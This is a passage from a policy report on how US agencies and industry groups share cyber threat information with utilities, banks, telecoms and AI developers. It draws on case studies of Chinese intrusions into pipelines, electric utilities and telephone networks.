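These labels resemble classification markings but are only a convention. A member who ignores one risks losing the others' trust or its place in the group, rather than prison. An amber report requires no clearances or approved room, so a utility's security chief can show it to the company's engineers the same morning. Recipients of a red report can't share it with colleagues, so they have the same trouble explaining their orders as cleared staff do.

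Trust also gets harder to maintain as a center grows. With 1,900 organizations connected, a company must assume that an attacker has broken into at least one of them and may read anything sent to all of them. Members and agencies therefore both have good reason to hold back their most sensitive findings.

### Sensors on utilities' networks

The Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP) lets electricity companies benefit from classified intelligence that most of their staff do not see. The E-ISAC manages the program with the Department of Energy. A participating company places a sensor, called an information sharing device, on its network. The sensor sends data about the company's traffic to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of the department's research centers, where analysts compare it with what the government knows about hostile groups, including classified intelligence.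 If they find a match, they tell the company, whose staff can ask what it means and how to respond. The E-ISAC also posts indicators from the program on its portal, so utilities without a sensor get some of the benefit.

CRISP only monitors and reports, which gives an intruder more time than the filter the Pentagon tested on defense contractors in 2011. But analysts who learn of a new attacker can search the data they have already collected, which the filter did not allow. Ball says such searches have revealed threats and gaps in defenses.

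Utilities that join CRISP give up some privacy. E&E News describes it as one of the few government-linked programs that actively scan private American networks, and reports that it worried some utilities. Participants keep ownership of their data. Ball told Congress that classified and unclassified information flows in both directions, so participants get more than a sanitized summary, but their employees would still need clearances to read the classified part.

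Ball says the program covers more than 90 percent of US electricity customers. A few large companies serve most of those customers, so many small utilities could still have no sensor. Participants pay a fee, and small utilities often lack the money to join or the staff to use what they would learn. Since 2018 the Department of Energy has helped some of them join, mostly cooperatives and city-owned utilities. This help has cost about $3 million a year in the past. A few of these utilities supply power to military sites in remote areas, so an attacker may be more interested in them than their size suggests. The program is also open to oil and gas companies, so the invented pipeline operator Northern Gas could apply.

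The strongest published evidence for CRISP concerns Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that seeks lasting access to American infrastructure. CRISP began reporting on the group to its participants and the Department of Energy in October 2022, seven months before Microsoft and the US government described it publicly. Ball says this allowed utilities to take precautions early. But the group had been active since mid-2021, and Ball, who was asking Congress for more money, did not say how many utilities found the intruders or changed their defenses.

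CRISP's sensors monitor office and other business networks, not the equipment that opens and closes circuits. The Department of Energy (2020) announced in December that it would test a link between CRISP and Essence, a sensor that inspects traffic on control systems and uses the physics of the grid to recognize attacks. Sensors on business networks also have trouble detecting intruders who, like Volt Typhoon, use a company's own administrative tools, because those tools leave few traces that match known indicators.

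### The smaller circle in banking

Banks solved the problem of trust partly by forming a second, smaller group. FS-ISAC has thousands of member institutions, including small credit unions and foreign companies. In 2016, eight of the largest American banks founded the Financial Systemic Analysis and Resilience Center to work more closely with the Treasury and the security agencies. In 2020, the center admitted large energy companies and became the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk.

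A small body suits sensitive work because its members can afford full-time analysts with clearances, the government has fewer people to vet, and each company knows which others are taking part. It can also study questions that one bank cannot answer alone, such as which payment systems would bring down others if they failed. Like nuclear operators identifying vital equipment, its analysts start with the damage an attack could do. A full assessment also has to describe the attacker.

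The drawback is that the companies that already had the most information also have the best. A regional bank gets what the large banks and agencies decide to release through FS-ISAC or a public advisory. Electricity took a different approach with the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP). The largest utilities also dominate that program, but the E-ISAC shares some of the findings with the rest of the industry.

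The Department of Energy is building the Energy Threat Analysis Center, which is closer to the banks' small group. Companies and officials meet there regularly, in classified and unclassified settings, to discuss matters such as the war in Ukraine and flaws in industrial equipment. The companies explain to intelligence analysts how the grid works, which can help the analysts see that a report they had thought minor is important. In December 2025 the center was still a pilot, and Ball asked Congress to authorize it.

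### Automated sharing and the missing measurements

CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, also runs Automated Indicator Sharing, a free exchange for companies in every sector. A participant's computer sends an indicator in a standard format, and other participants' computers can load it without anyone having to read it. Participants stay anonymous to one another unless they agree to be named, according to CISA's *Information Sharing and Awareness*.

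Early in the program, the Homeland Security official Andy Ozment said that it had reached three dozen companies and was adding a handful a week, according to E&E News' *DOE seeks to offer cyberthreat-sharing defenses to small utilities*. Ozment described it as a good first step for small businesses that had never handled indicators, and said that it would not make attackers' lives impossible, "but it certainly makes their job harder".

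The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through the exchange had fallen by more than 90 percent between 2020 and 2022, in part because a major federal contributor had stopped sending data. The drop shows how much the exchange depended on a few sources, but not how much protection companies lost. Most of the indicators that Tostes and colleagues studied never matched anything, and if the missing ones were mostly of that kind, companies would hardly have noticed. But the loss could be serious if they included fresh indicators from a federal agency with good sources.

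GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025), a letter to the Secretary of Homeland Security, reports that CISA had not assessed its methods for sharing cyber threat information with infrastructure companies. The agency could use e-mail alerts, automated feeds, meetings and briefings, but it had no systematic evidence about which of these led companies to act. GAO also found that CISA had not given the agencies responsible for each sector enough guidance on updating their plans for working with industry.

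The people who pay for the electricity center have a similar complaint. In July 2026, APPA, LPPC and TAPS asked NERC to define what improvements it expects from major investments and then measure them. They named threat intelligence as an area where NERC might be duplicating federal work. The E-ISAC publishes figures for its membership and coverage, and it quotes satisfied members in its guide. It would be more useful to ask a sample of utilities what they changed because of one important alert, and whether they had already learned of the threat from a commercial supplier.

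### The law that protects companies when they share

Company lawyers may object to sharing because a customer might sue over data in a log file, a competitor might allege collusion, or a journalist might obtain the report from a government office. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addresses most of these concerns. As Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains, it protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share indicators of a cyber threat with the federal government or each other. It also exempts what they give the government from public-records requests. The Act doesn't require companies to share, but those that do must follow its procedures, which include removing personal information unrelated to the threat.

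The Act was written to last ten years and expired on September 30, 2025. Congress has since renewed it for short periods, with gaps between them. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported that the latest extension moved the expiry date to December 11, 2026.

Most of those involved, including Trump administration officials, want a longer renewal. The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the law. Paul wants any long extension to ban the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech, because of past work by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Paul of confusing the agency with the Act, which has the same initials. Peters has introduced two bills to extend the law through fiscal 2035, one of which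 would also have retroactively protected companies for what they shared while the law had lapsed.

Congress could also renew the information-sharing law through the annual defense bill. The House version includes a ten-year extension, but the Senate version does not, according to Starks (2026) in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. On November 1, 35 business groups asked the negotiators to keep the extension. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, lists banks and utilities among the industries behind the request. The groups argued that AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws so fast that defenders must share information immediately, and that they will do so only if they are sure of their legal position.

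So far the uncertainty seems to have done less harm than that argument implies. Ball said the Act's expiry would have no immediate effect on the E-ISAC's operations. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call there had not been "too much change". He thought the doubt might have discouraged new companies from starting to share, which would be hard to detect because there is no record of what a company that never joined would have reported. Existing members may also have kept sharing because they expected Congress to renew the law each time, and they might be less willing to do so during a long lapse.

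Daniel also wants Congress to update the Act's definitions for AI so that they clearly cover distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Daniel thinks the existing wording could be stretched to cover much of what AI companies need to share, but a lawyer who has to decide quickly whether to release a report would prefer explicit wording.

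### Replacing the advisory council

The 2015 Act was designed for sharing technical data, but companies and officials also need to talk. For years they did so under the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which the Department of Homeland Security created in 2006. Federal law generally requires groups that advise the government to announce their meetings and open them to the public. CIPAC was exempt, so a council of utility executives could discuss the grid's weak points with officials in private.

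The Trump administration abolished CIPAC in 2025, and experts and infrastructure operators protested. More than a year later, the Department of Homeland Security proposed a replacement called ANCHOR-CI (Geller, 2026, *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*).

Liability has been a point of dispute in the replacement. An exemption from the open-meetings rules keeps a discussion out of public view, but does not by itself stop a shareholder from suing over a weakness that an executive described there, or a regulator from acting on it. The 2015 Act might cover an executive who shares an intruder's address or a method of defeating a security control. It is less likely to cover a broader discussion of how many transformers the company could do without, or how few guards it has at night. Officials would need those details to work out with companies what sort of attack the grid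 should be able to withstand.

### What members learn about attackers

The centers mostly exchange indicators and warnings. The E-ISAC asks its members to report signs of threats such as scanning, malicious files, strange logins, drones near substations, cut wires and gunfire. It returns much of this as an automated feed of indicators, bulletins about particular threats, and reports on weaknesses visible from the internet. Companies that submit records of their physical incidents get a comparison with others in the industry.

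North Korea has placed thousands of its IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under invented identities. The E-ISAC has circulated many of those identities, along with network addresses, and some members replied that they had received applications from the same people. A personnel department can act on such a warning the same day. The warning is also evidence of a lasting risk, that a state will try to place an employee inside the company, but the utility has to infer this itself and decide how many such employees to plan for.

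The center deals with attackers' capabilities in a few places. Its guide asks members to pass on relevant assessments from law enforcement or intelligence agencies, including an attacker's suspected intent. The center also collects accounts of attackers' methods. Every two years it runs GridEx, a large exercise in which utilities respond to an invented combination of cyber and physical attacks. Planners have to decide what the attackers in the scenario can do, but the scenario is meant to give participants difficult practice and does not set a level of attack that each company must be able to defeat.

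The E-ISAC has held more than 25 workshops since 2017 on a method it calls design basis threat. The nuclear industry uses the same term, but the E-ISAC's workshops are not based on a regulator's threat statement. Utilities work through attack scenarios, decide which consequences they could not accept, and choose physical upgrades to prevent them. This is a sensible way to design a substation fence, but two neighboring utilities could follow the method carefully and still prepare for attackers of very different strength. Neither would know whether the intelligence agencies considered its choice realistic.

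An ISAC could in principle produce a common assumption for its sector. It sees attacks on many companies, and groups such as the Energy Threat Analysis Center give some of its staff access to classified discussions. But unlike a list of indicators, a common assumption would require companies below the stated level to spend money or explain to their boards why they had not, and a regulator might adopt it as a requirement. Because an ISAC is voluntary and depends on its members' goodwill, it has little reason to start an argument with them over these consequences.

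## Chinese intrusions into pipelines, utilities and telephone networks: how operators were told

Chinese state hackers have broken into American gas pipeline companies, small utilities and the largest telephone networks since 2011. Officials, reporters and security companies have published enough to establish when most of the break-ins, warnings to operators and public disclosures happened.

| Campaign | Earliest known activity | Government aware | Private warning | Public disclosure |
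|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas pipelines | December 2011 | March 2012 | Industry-wide alert on March 29, 2012 | May 2012; official attribution to China in July 2021 |
| Volt Typhoon | Mid-2021 | October 2022 or earlier | Some utilities from October 2022; Littleton, Massachusetts, in November 2023 | May 2023 |
| Salt Typhoon | About August 2021, going by published internet addresses | Date not public | White House meeting with executives in November 2024 | Fall 2024 |

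### Gas pipelines, 2011 to 2013

Pipeline companies noticed this campaign themselves. From December 9, 2011, carefully chosen employees received e-mails that seemed to come from colleagues, with links or attachments that gave the attackers hidden access to the company's office network. Washingtonian (2012), a Washington city magazine, reported that several operators alerted the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in March 2012. The department's team for industrial control systems, ICS-CERT, compared the malicious files and concluded that they belonged to a single campaign. In its April newsletter, ICS-CERT (2012) acknowledged that it could not have formed an overall view without the companies' reports.

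Officials visited the affected companies and held classified briefings around the country, but they did not alert the whole industry until March 29, when ICS-CERT posted a notice on a secure website. Washingtonian described the interval as "a kind of digital stakeout", in which investigators watched the intruders. The stakeout explains at most about four weeks of delay, because the first reports arrived in March. The earliest e-mails were more than fifteen weeks old by March 29, and the government apparently did not know about them for most of that time.

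The Christian Science Monitor reported that the alert also told companies to leave the spies in place as long as operations did not seem to be in danger. ICS-CERT contradicted this in its newsletter, writing that it did "NOT" recommend letting intrusions persist and was helping companies remove them. It also advised companies to copy the evidence on an infected computer before cleaning it. The alert may have asked companies to pause for this step, and somebody may have misread that as an order to leave the spies in place. The text of the alert would settle the question, but DHS restricted its circulation.

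The alerts were unclassified, but ICS-CERT considered the indicators too sensitive for public channels and kept them on its secure portal. The newsletter promoted the portal as "one of the best kept secrets in the critical infrastructure world". Chemical Facility Security News (2013), a blog, quoted a later notice urging energy companies to request portal access because attackers were trying to reach control systems through office networks. A company without an account learned from such a notice that it was in danger, but did not get the indicators it needed to check its own networks.

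Companies with access got enough detail to search their networks. By May 7, 2012, the list included file signatures, server names and the titles of infected attachments. At one manufacturer, ICS-CERT checked files on about 1,700 machines and used network logs to find computers that had contacted suspicious sites.

Another company went further, as ICS-CERT (2012) described in its June/July newsletter. The attackers had targeted this energy company but apparently failed to get in. Its managers had thought it infeasible to disconnect the control systems from the office network. But when they looked at what employees needed, they found that one manual data transfer a day would do, and they decided to keep the systems disconnected indefinitely. Knowing that somebody was targeting pipeline companies seems to have been enough to prompt this change, without any public statement about who the attackers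 were.

The government took far longer to name the attacker. In February 2013, The Christian Science Monitor's *Cyberattack leaves natural gas pipelines vulnerable to sabotage* described a restricted DHS report that listed 23 targeted operators but did not mention China. Earlier that month, the security firm Mandiant had traced attacks on 141 companies to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. Independent researchers told the newspaper that the indicators from the pipeline attacks matched those of the unit. The United States did not officially blame Chinese state-sponsored hackers until July 20, 2021.

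That attribution came in advisory AA21-201A, CISA's *Chinese Gas Pipeline Intrusion Campaign, 2011 to 2013*, which the agency wrote with the FBI. It counts 13 confirmed compromises among the 23 operators, three near misses and seven cases in which investigators could not establish how far the intruders got. (One passage still gives eight, although CISA corrected the figure elsewhere on the day of publication.)

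The advisory's judgment of the attackers' purpose would have mattered more to an engineer than the name of the country. CISA and the FBI concluded that China wanted to be able to damage pipelines or disrupt their operation, and that it had reached the networks controlling pumps and valves at several companies. In mid-2012 ICS-CERT had called the intent unknown. One victim had planted decoy documents to learn what the intruders wanted. Within 15 minutes, they took the files that seemed to concern control systems and ignored the financial ones. Managers with security clearances may have heard this result in a briefing, but the rest of the industry could have used it years earlier to argue for separating office and control networks.

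### Volt Typhoon and the utility in Littleton

CRISP, the electricity industry's monitoring program, began reporting on Volt Typhoon in October 2022, and the public descriptions followed in May 2023. In February 2023, the group broke into the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a public utility serving two Massachusetts towns. Larger utilities in the program were already getting reports about the group by then.

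The FBI told Littleton about the intruder on the Friday before Thanksgiving, in November 2023. According to the American Public Power Association, the general manager, Nick Lawler, took the call and thought it sounded like a scam, partly because the caller wanted him to click on a link sent to his personal e-mail address. Lawler then phoned the local FBI office and still had doubts. Federal agents arrived on Monday morning. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, says the assistant general manager, David Ketchen, took the call. The warning was genuine, but it was less useful because the utility and the FBI had no established way to confirm each other's identity.

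WaterISAC's *Dragos Case Study of Volt Typhoon's Breach* (2025), from the water industry's information-sharing center, dates the break-in to February 2023. A break-in that month came at most 289 days before the FBI's call, so the 300 days in SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* is either rounded or includes time after the warning.

The FBI told the Littleton utility that it had an intruder, and Dragos, a private industrial cybersecurity firm, found out much of what the intruder was doing. Littleton was already installing Dragos sensors with help from a government-funded grant program, and it sped up the work after the FBI's call. Dragos reports in its own case study that the sensors caught the group moving between computers close to the utility's control equipment. The group was collecting data on those control systems, but it did not compromise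 sensitive customer data. Littleton removed the intruder and redesigned its network. Dragos sells the sensors and so has a commercial interest in this account, but neither the FBI's call nor a public advisory could have shown how the intruder moved through the network.

Accounts differ on how the group got in. *Dark Reading*, the research organization MITRE's summary of a trade-press article, attributes the break-in to a year-old firewall flaw. Lawler told Boston 25 News' *Targeting American Utilities* that it was a "zero-day", a flaw with no fix yet. If MITRE is right, Littleton could perhaps have kept the group out with a routine update and no intelligence.

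Secrecy may still have delayed the warning to the utility. Lawler was told that Littleton was one of about 200 victims, but the FBI has not disclosed when it identified them, so outsiders cannot tell whether it waited before calling. The public advisory had been out for six months when the FBI called, but it had not helped Littleton find the intruder. A small utility without sensors or security analysts would struggle to tell the group's use of administrative tools from ordinary maintenance, even with a good description of the method.

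Operators also learned about the group's purpose from the press. In July 2023 the *New York Times* reported that officials were hunting for Chinese code that could cut off power and water to military bases. WaterISAC sent its members excerpts and urged utilities that serve bases to read the whole article. In February 2024, nine months after the first advisory, US agencies warned in a second one that the group was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis. In the pipeline case, the gap was nine years.

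### Private researchers fill in the methods

Zetter (2026) points out in *Silent Train* that officials called Volt Typhoon highly sophisticated for years without providing much evidence. Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecommunications company Lumen, provided the evidence in October 2026. It had spent three years tracking a system it calls Silent Train, which the group uses to reach its targets.

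The hackers link several compromised devices, such as home routers, into a chain, use it once to enter one target, then discard it. They often leave within hours or minutes and erase their traces. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group could build a new chain in under two minutes and that sessions averaged about four hours. The group used more than 27 classes of device and kept particular types for particular positions in the chain. It also exploited previously unknown flaws in four products that companies use to manage their networks.

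A list of internet addresses would be nearly worthless against such a group, but the researchers' findings, which anyone could read without a clearance, come close to a capability assumption. An engineer can infer from them that the attacker may exploit an unknown flaw in a central management system, stay for only an afternoon, and leave nothing behind on the machine. The design should therefore send copies of its logs somewhere the attacker cannot reach.

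Some of the research also led to an immediate repair. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Cisco SD-WAN Zero-Day Exploitation Tied to Volt Typhoon's 'Silent Train' Network* that researchers at Cisco and Lumen connected the Silent Train network to attacks on a specific flaw in Cisco equipment that links a company's offices. Operators that own the equipment can look for the flaw by its number.

Lumen could find this because it carries a large amount of other companies' internet traffic, which few utilities or even security firms can see. It notified hundreds of victims privately before publishing. Some victims may still be missing from public accounts. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, cites sources who say the operation also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities.

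### Salt Typhoon in the telephone networks

Salt Typhoon breached at least nine major American telephone and internet providers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. The group targeted the phones of senior politicians, among them Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate. Orion Policy Institute's *APT Profile* (2026) links the group to China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security.

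Government and companies each found parts of the campaign. In January 2025 Jen Easterly, then director of CISA, said the agency had spotted the same intruders in federal networks before it understood what they were doing to telephone companies. T-Mobile's staff discovered hackers in their own network in 2024 after months of looking for suspicious activity. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that security chief Jeff Simon and three colleagues went to a data center in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable of a compromised system. T-Mobile largely escaped the wider breach because it had detected the intrusion early.

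White House officials met telecommunications executives on November 22, 2024, to share intelligence on the campaign, about two months after the press began reporting the breaches. The officials did not publish what they shared, so the public cannot judge whether the executives learned more than their own investigators had found. General advice on securing telephone networks followed in December. The NSA advisory listing the intruders' commands and file names, which an engineer could search for on a router, did not come out until August 2025.

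In June 2022, a report commissioned by CISA found "major structural vulnerabilities" in the national telephone networks. Gallagher (2026) reports in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* that CISA withheld it for four years despite pressure from Congress to publish it. Senator Ron Wyden, whose office describes the report as unclassified, argues that early release would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the Salt Typhoon breaches.

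Wyden's case is plausible but hard to prove. The report criticized SS7, an old system through which telephone networks exchange calls and messages. Two former officials said the hackers did not use SS7 to get into American networks, and one of the officials said they used it only for some early reconnaissance. Congress would also have had to pass a law, and the companies to rebuild equipment, within about two years, and the hackers had probably started work before the report existed. Still, the report described weaknesses in the companies' networks rather than espionage secrets. The strongest argument for withholding it was that foreign hackers might read it too, but Salt Typhoon evidently got into the networks without it.

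*Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a House inquiry into three Chinese state-owned carriers that kept equipment, data center space and network connections in the United States after federal crackdowns. One of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. That does not prove the carrier helped, because internet traffic can cross a network without its owner taking part in an attack.

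### Warning early or watching longer

Officials have good reasons to wait before they warn an entire industry. An early alert can expose the source that revealed the intrusion. Investigators may also need time to learn whether the intruders are criminals or a state, and to find every way in before they close any. The pipeline campaign shows how quickly attackers react. Immediately after one company had removed its intruder and reset its passwords, a man claiming to survey security practices for a large computer security firm began calling its network engineers. He asked about firewalls and intrusion detection, and his number turned out to be out of service.

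Public action can also push attackers toward better methods. According to Kapko, Volt Typhoon relied more heavily on Silent Train after the FBI disrupted its earlier network of hacked devices in early 2024. The group had been using Silent Train since late 2023, so the disruption probably sped up a change that had already begun.

But the company under attack bears the risk of watching the intruders. If they can find and copy control-system files within 15 minutes, they may get what they came for even if the watching is brief. The watchers may also misjudge the danger to the company. In 2012 the government did not know what the pipeline hackers wanted, and many victims had too little monitoring on their control networks to notice if the hackers had reached those networks.

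Officials can avoid much of this conflict by separating a warning to a victim from a public account of the attacker. The FBI could tell Littleton that it had an intruder without explaining how the bureau knew. Lumen notified hundreds of organizations while it kept studying the group, and the group went on using Silent Train. A notified company might leak or react clumsily, but that risk is easier to justify than leaving a known victim uninformed. Conclusions about an attacker's purpose usually draw on many cases, so an agency can often publish them without pointing to any one source. The nine-year wait over the pipelines is therefore harder to defend than the four-week stakeout.

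### What the record of detected attacks leaves out

All three campaigns became public because somebody noticed them, and any such record will overrepresent the methods that are easiest to notice. Even in the pipeline campaign, missing logs left investigators unsure whether seven of the 23 targets had been breached. The attackers' success rate could be anywhere from 57 percent, if none of the seven were breached, to 87 percent, if all were.

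A lack of reports can also be misleading. In mid-2012 ICS-CERT had received no reports of intruders in pipeline control networks, but it cautioned that poor monitoring might be the reason. The 2021 advisory concluded that the intruders had reached several of these networks.

Incident counts have the same weakness. Reports to ICS-CERT rose from 41 in 2010 to 198 in 2011, while its visits to affected sites fell from eight to seven. The team attributed the rise in reports partly to better contact with companies and greater awareness. A few years later, advanced intruders accounted for roughly 55 percent of 245 reported incidents, according to FedTech's *DHS Finds Most Critical Infrastructure Attacks Involve APTs* (2015). ICS-CERT warned that many more incidents went unreported, and nobody knows whether those were mostly minor or mostly too skillful to detect.

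Lumen's lead researcher, Michael Horka, acknowledged to Kapko that the company's findings were not "a complete census of Volt Typhoon activity". Lumen detects traffic between devices, so it would not detect an employee who copies files for a foreign intelligence service, or a flaw that a supplier built into equipment before delivery.

Disclosed campaigns therefore show only the minimum a state can do. A company can safely assume that a Chinese state group can use unknown flaws, keep or regain access for years, and erase its tracks, because one such group has done all three. It cannot rule out a method just because no published case includes it. Intelligence agencies can partly correct for this, since a spy or an intercepted message may reveal an operation that no victim has noticed. Their knowledge is also incomplete, as the government's uncertainty about the pipeline hackers in 2012 showed,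 and a company that reads only public reports cannot tell how much more a state can do than those reports describe.

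## AI developers: what the US government has offered since 2024

Since October 2024 the US government has offered AI developers several kinds of help against foreign spies. Some of the main offers would not involve sharing intelligence, and the government has published little about what it has delivered. Developers have no public equivalent of the nuclear industry's design basis threat (DBT).

| Offer | Date | What it involves for developers | Known result by early December 2026 |
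|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Memorandum 25 | October 2024 | More intelligence work on spying against AI companies | Rescinded in June 2026 |
| AI information-sharing center | July 2025 | Exchange of threat information among companies and agencies | Still a draft plan in February 2026 |
| Gold Eagle clearinghouse | June 2, 2026 | Coordinated repair of software flaws | Running since July 14, 2026 |
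| Security partnerships under NSPM-11 | June 5, 2026 | Possible threat intelligence, vetting help and technical support | Due by October 3, 2026; agencies do not appear to have announced any |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Internal controls and audits | Companies to hire auditors by December 31 |

### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

The Biden administration judged in its *National Security Memorandum on AI* (NSM-25, 2024) that foreign states "almost certainly" wanted to take American advances in AI for their own security purposes. It listed methods that rivals had used against American science: research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and advanced cyber espionage.

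The memorandum gave the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), working with other agencies, two tasks. The office had 90 days to help review the government's intelligence priorities so that agencies would better identify foreign threats to AI companies and chipmakers. It had 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them.

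Such a list could have given AI developers a starting point for a capability assumption. A security team could have checked its defenses against each route of attack, although the list would not have described the attackers' skill, numbers or patience. But that part of the memorandum did not require agencies to show developers the list. It provided for only "appropriate Government assistance" to private organizations where necessary, though a classified annex may have gone further. The deadlines, January 22 and April 22, 2025, also fell after President Trump took office, so the officials who had set the tasks had left before they could use the results.

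Trump rescinded NSM-25 on June 5, 2026. Its successor, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), instead directs the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize collecting and analyzing intelligence on foreign AI technologies, uses and policies that threaten the United States. An analyst with that task would study Chinese models and chips, and might learn only by chance about a group trying to steal weights from an American company. The memorandum provides for sharing the findings with allies and partners but does not mention developers. NSPM-11 also has a classified annex, which may retain the earlier priority.

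### What section 4(c) offers

The offer to developers is in section 4(c) of NSPM-11. It gave the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The aim is to help secure the most advanced American AI. The only threat the section names is malicious distillation, the copying of a model through its answers. Several of the kinds of help it lists have precedents in other industries:

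| Possible help | Closest precedent | What the memorandum leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | The NSA's exchange with defense contractors | Whether it would be classified, and whether it would cover attackers' capabilities or only indicators |
| Vetting of staff | Background checks at nuclear plants | Whether vetted staff could read any intelligence |
| Joint AI red-team exercises | Mock attacks at nuclear plants | Whether the teams would attack a company's network or only test its models |
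| Data center security | Barriers and guards designed around the DBT | How strong an attacker to plan for, and who would pay |
| Technical support like that for defense contractors | The NSA's free filters and network tests | Whether companies without defense contracts qualify |

The section also lists joint research that companies could not undertake alone. The officials must develop partnerships, but every item on the list is optional because a partnership "may include" it. An agency could comply by running one research project and never show a developer a threat report. Companies can also decline to take part, according to the law firm summary Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The memorandum depends on available funds and gives companies no right enforceable in court.

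Section 4(c) does not mention clearances. Help with vetting might reveal that a job applicant has ties to a foreign intelligence service, but passing the check would not entitle an employee to read classified reports. A developer that sells only to the public would still need a sponsor for a facility clearance. An agency might cite a partnership as the legitimate need the rules require, though the memorandum contains no instruction to do so.

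The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) have no assigned role in the partnerships, though both have experience with companies that have never handled classified information. The FBI warned the Littleton utility about its intruder, and DHS runs the clearance program for infrastructure companies.

On October 4, the day after the deadline, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using the administration's name for AI. It will coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, infrastructure companies and civil society groups, according to Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the task force. Clayton is also one of the four officials responsible for the partnerships, so the task force would be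 a natural place to run them. However, the announcement is not evidence that any developer has received intelligence.

The lack of any announced partnership is only weak evidence that nothing has happened. VandeHei describes talks between the administration and developers that stayed secret for months. Still, the agencies could protect the intelligence without hiding the program. The NSA publishes the number of defense contractors enrolled in its services, and it could do the same for AI developers without exposing an intelligence source.

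### What developers tell the NSA

More is public about what developers give the government than about what they receive. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, provides for a classified benchmark of AI models' ability to carry out advanced cyber operations. Developers of the most capable models, called "covered frontier models", can volunteer to give the government limited access to them before release. The order creates no mandatory license, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for experts considering government work, explains that the NSA's director decides which models qualify. OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should evaluate the models.

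The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wants access to all AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). VandeHei reports, without naming sources, that the NSA scrutinizes unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them. According to VandeHei, the administration has also rejected or pulled back several models. If this is accurate, the testing is less voluntary in practice than it is officially.

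VandeHei's main story is that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. CAISI is the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption.

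The episode shows that developers and the NSA can discuss a sensitive finding for months without a leak. But if officials consider a theft likely enough to request a pause, the companies need to know how the thieves might get in, whether through a flaw in a network, a bribed employee or a supplier. That detail may have been missing from the exchange. VandeHei reports the officials' fear but not whether they gave the companies this information, without which a developer would not know what capabilities to assume the thieves have.

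The NSA deals with AI companies through its Super Intelligence Security Center, formerly the AI Security Center. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* describes the center's purpose as promoting secure AI in national security systems and the defense industrial base. That scope includes developers with military contracts but may exclude those that sell only to the public. The page also gives a broader goal of defending the nation's AI through "Intel-Driven collaboration with industry". The center is part of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, whose analysts already exchange nonpublic information with defense contractors, so the NSA would not need to build a new channel for AI developers.

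Some companies may be wary of partnering with a spy agency. The Washington Times (2024) asked Walter, an NSA official, whether such partnerships would make American companies targets. Walter dismissed the question and insisted that the collaboration center's work with companies had no role in offensive cyber operations. A leading AI developer is probably a target already, but its foreign customers might find Walter's assurance harder to accept.

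### Software flaws and public advisories

The June 2 order also created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the government launched on July 14. *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, lists its members as the National Cyber Director and the heads of the Treasury, the Defense Department, DHS, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Their job is to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm the ones that companies and agencies report, and decide which to repair first. The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank flaws from several industries.

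Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes the Gold Eagle clearinghouse as a way for AI developers and providers of essential services to share information about software flaws. Developers may contribute more than they receive, because their models are very good at finding flaws. They still benefit as users of the same software, since a patch protects them from anyone who planned to exploit the flaw. But the clearinghouse is not designed to tell a developer which states want its model weights, and patches don't stop an employee with a valid password from copying them.

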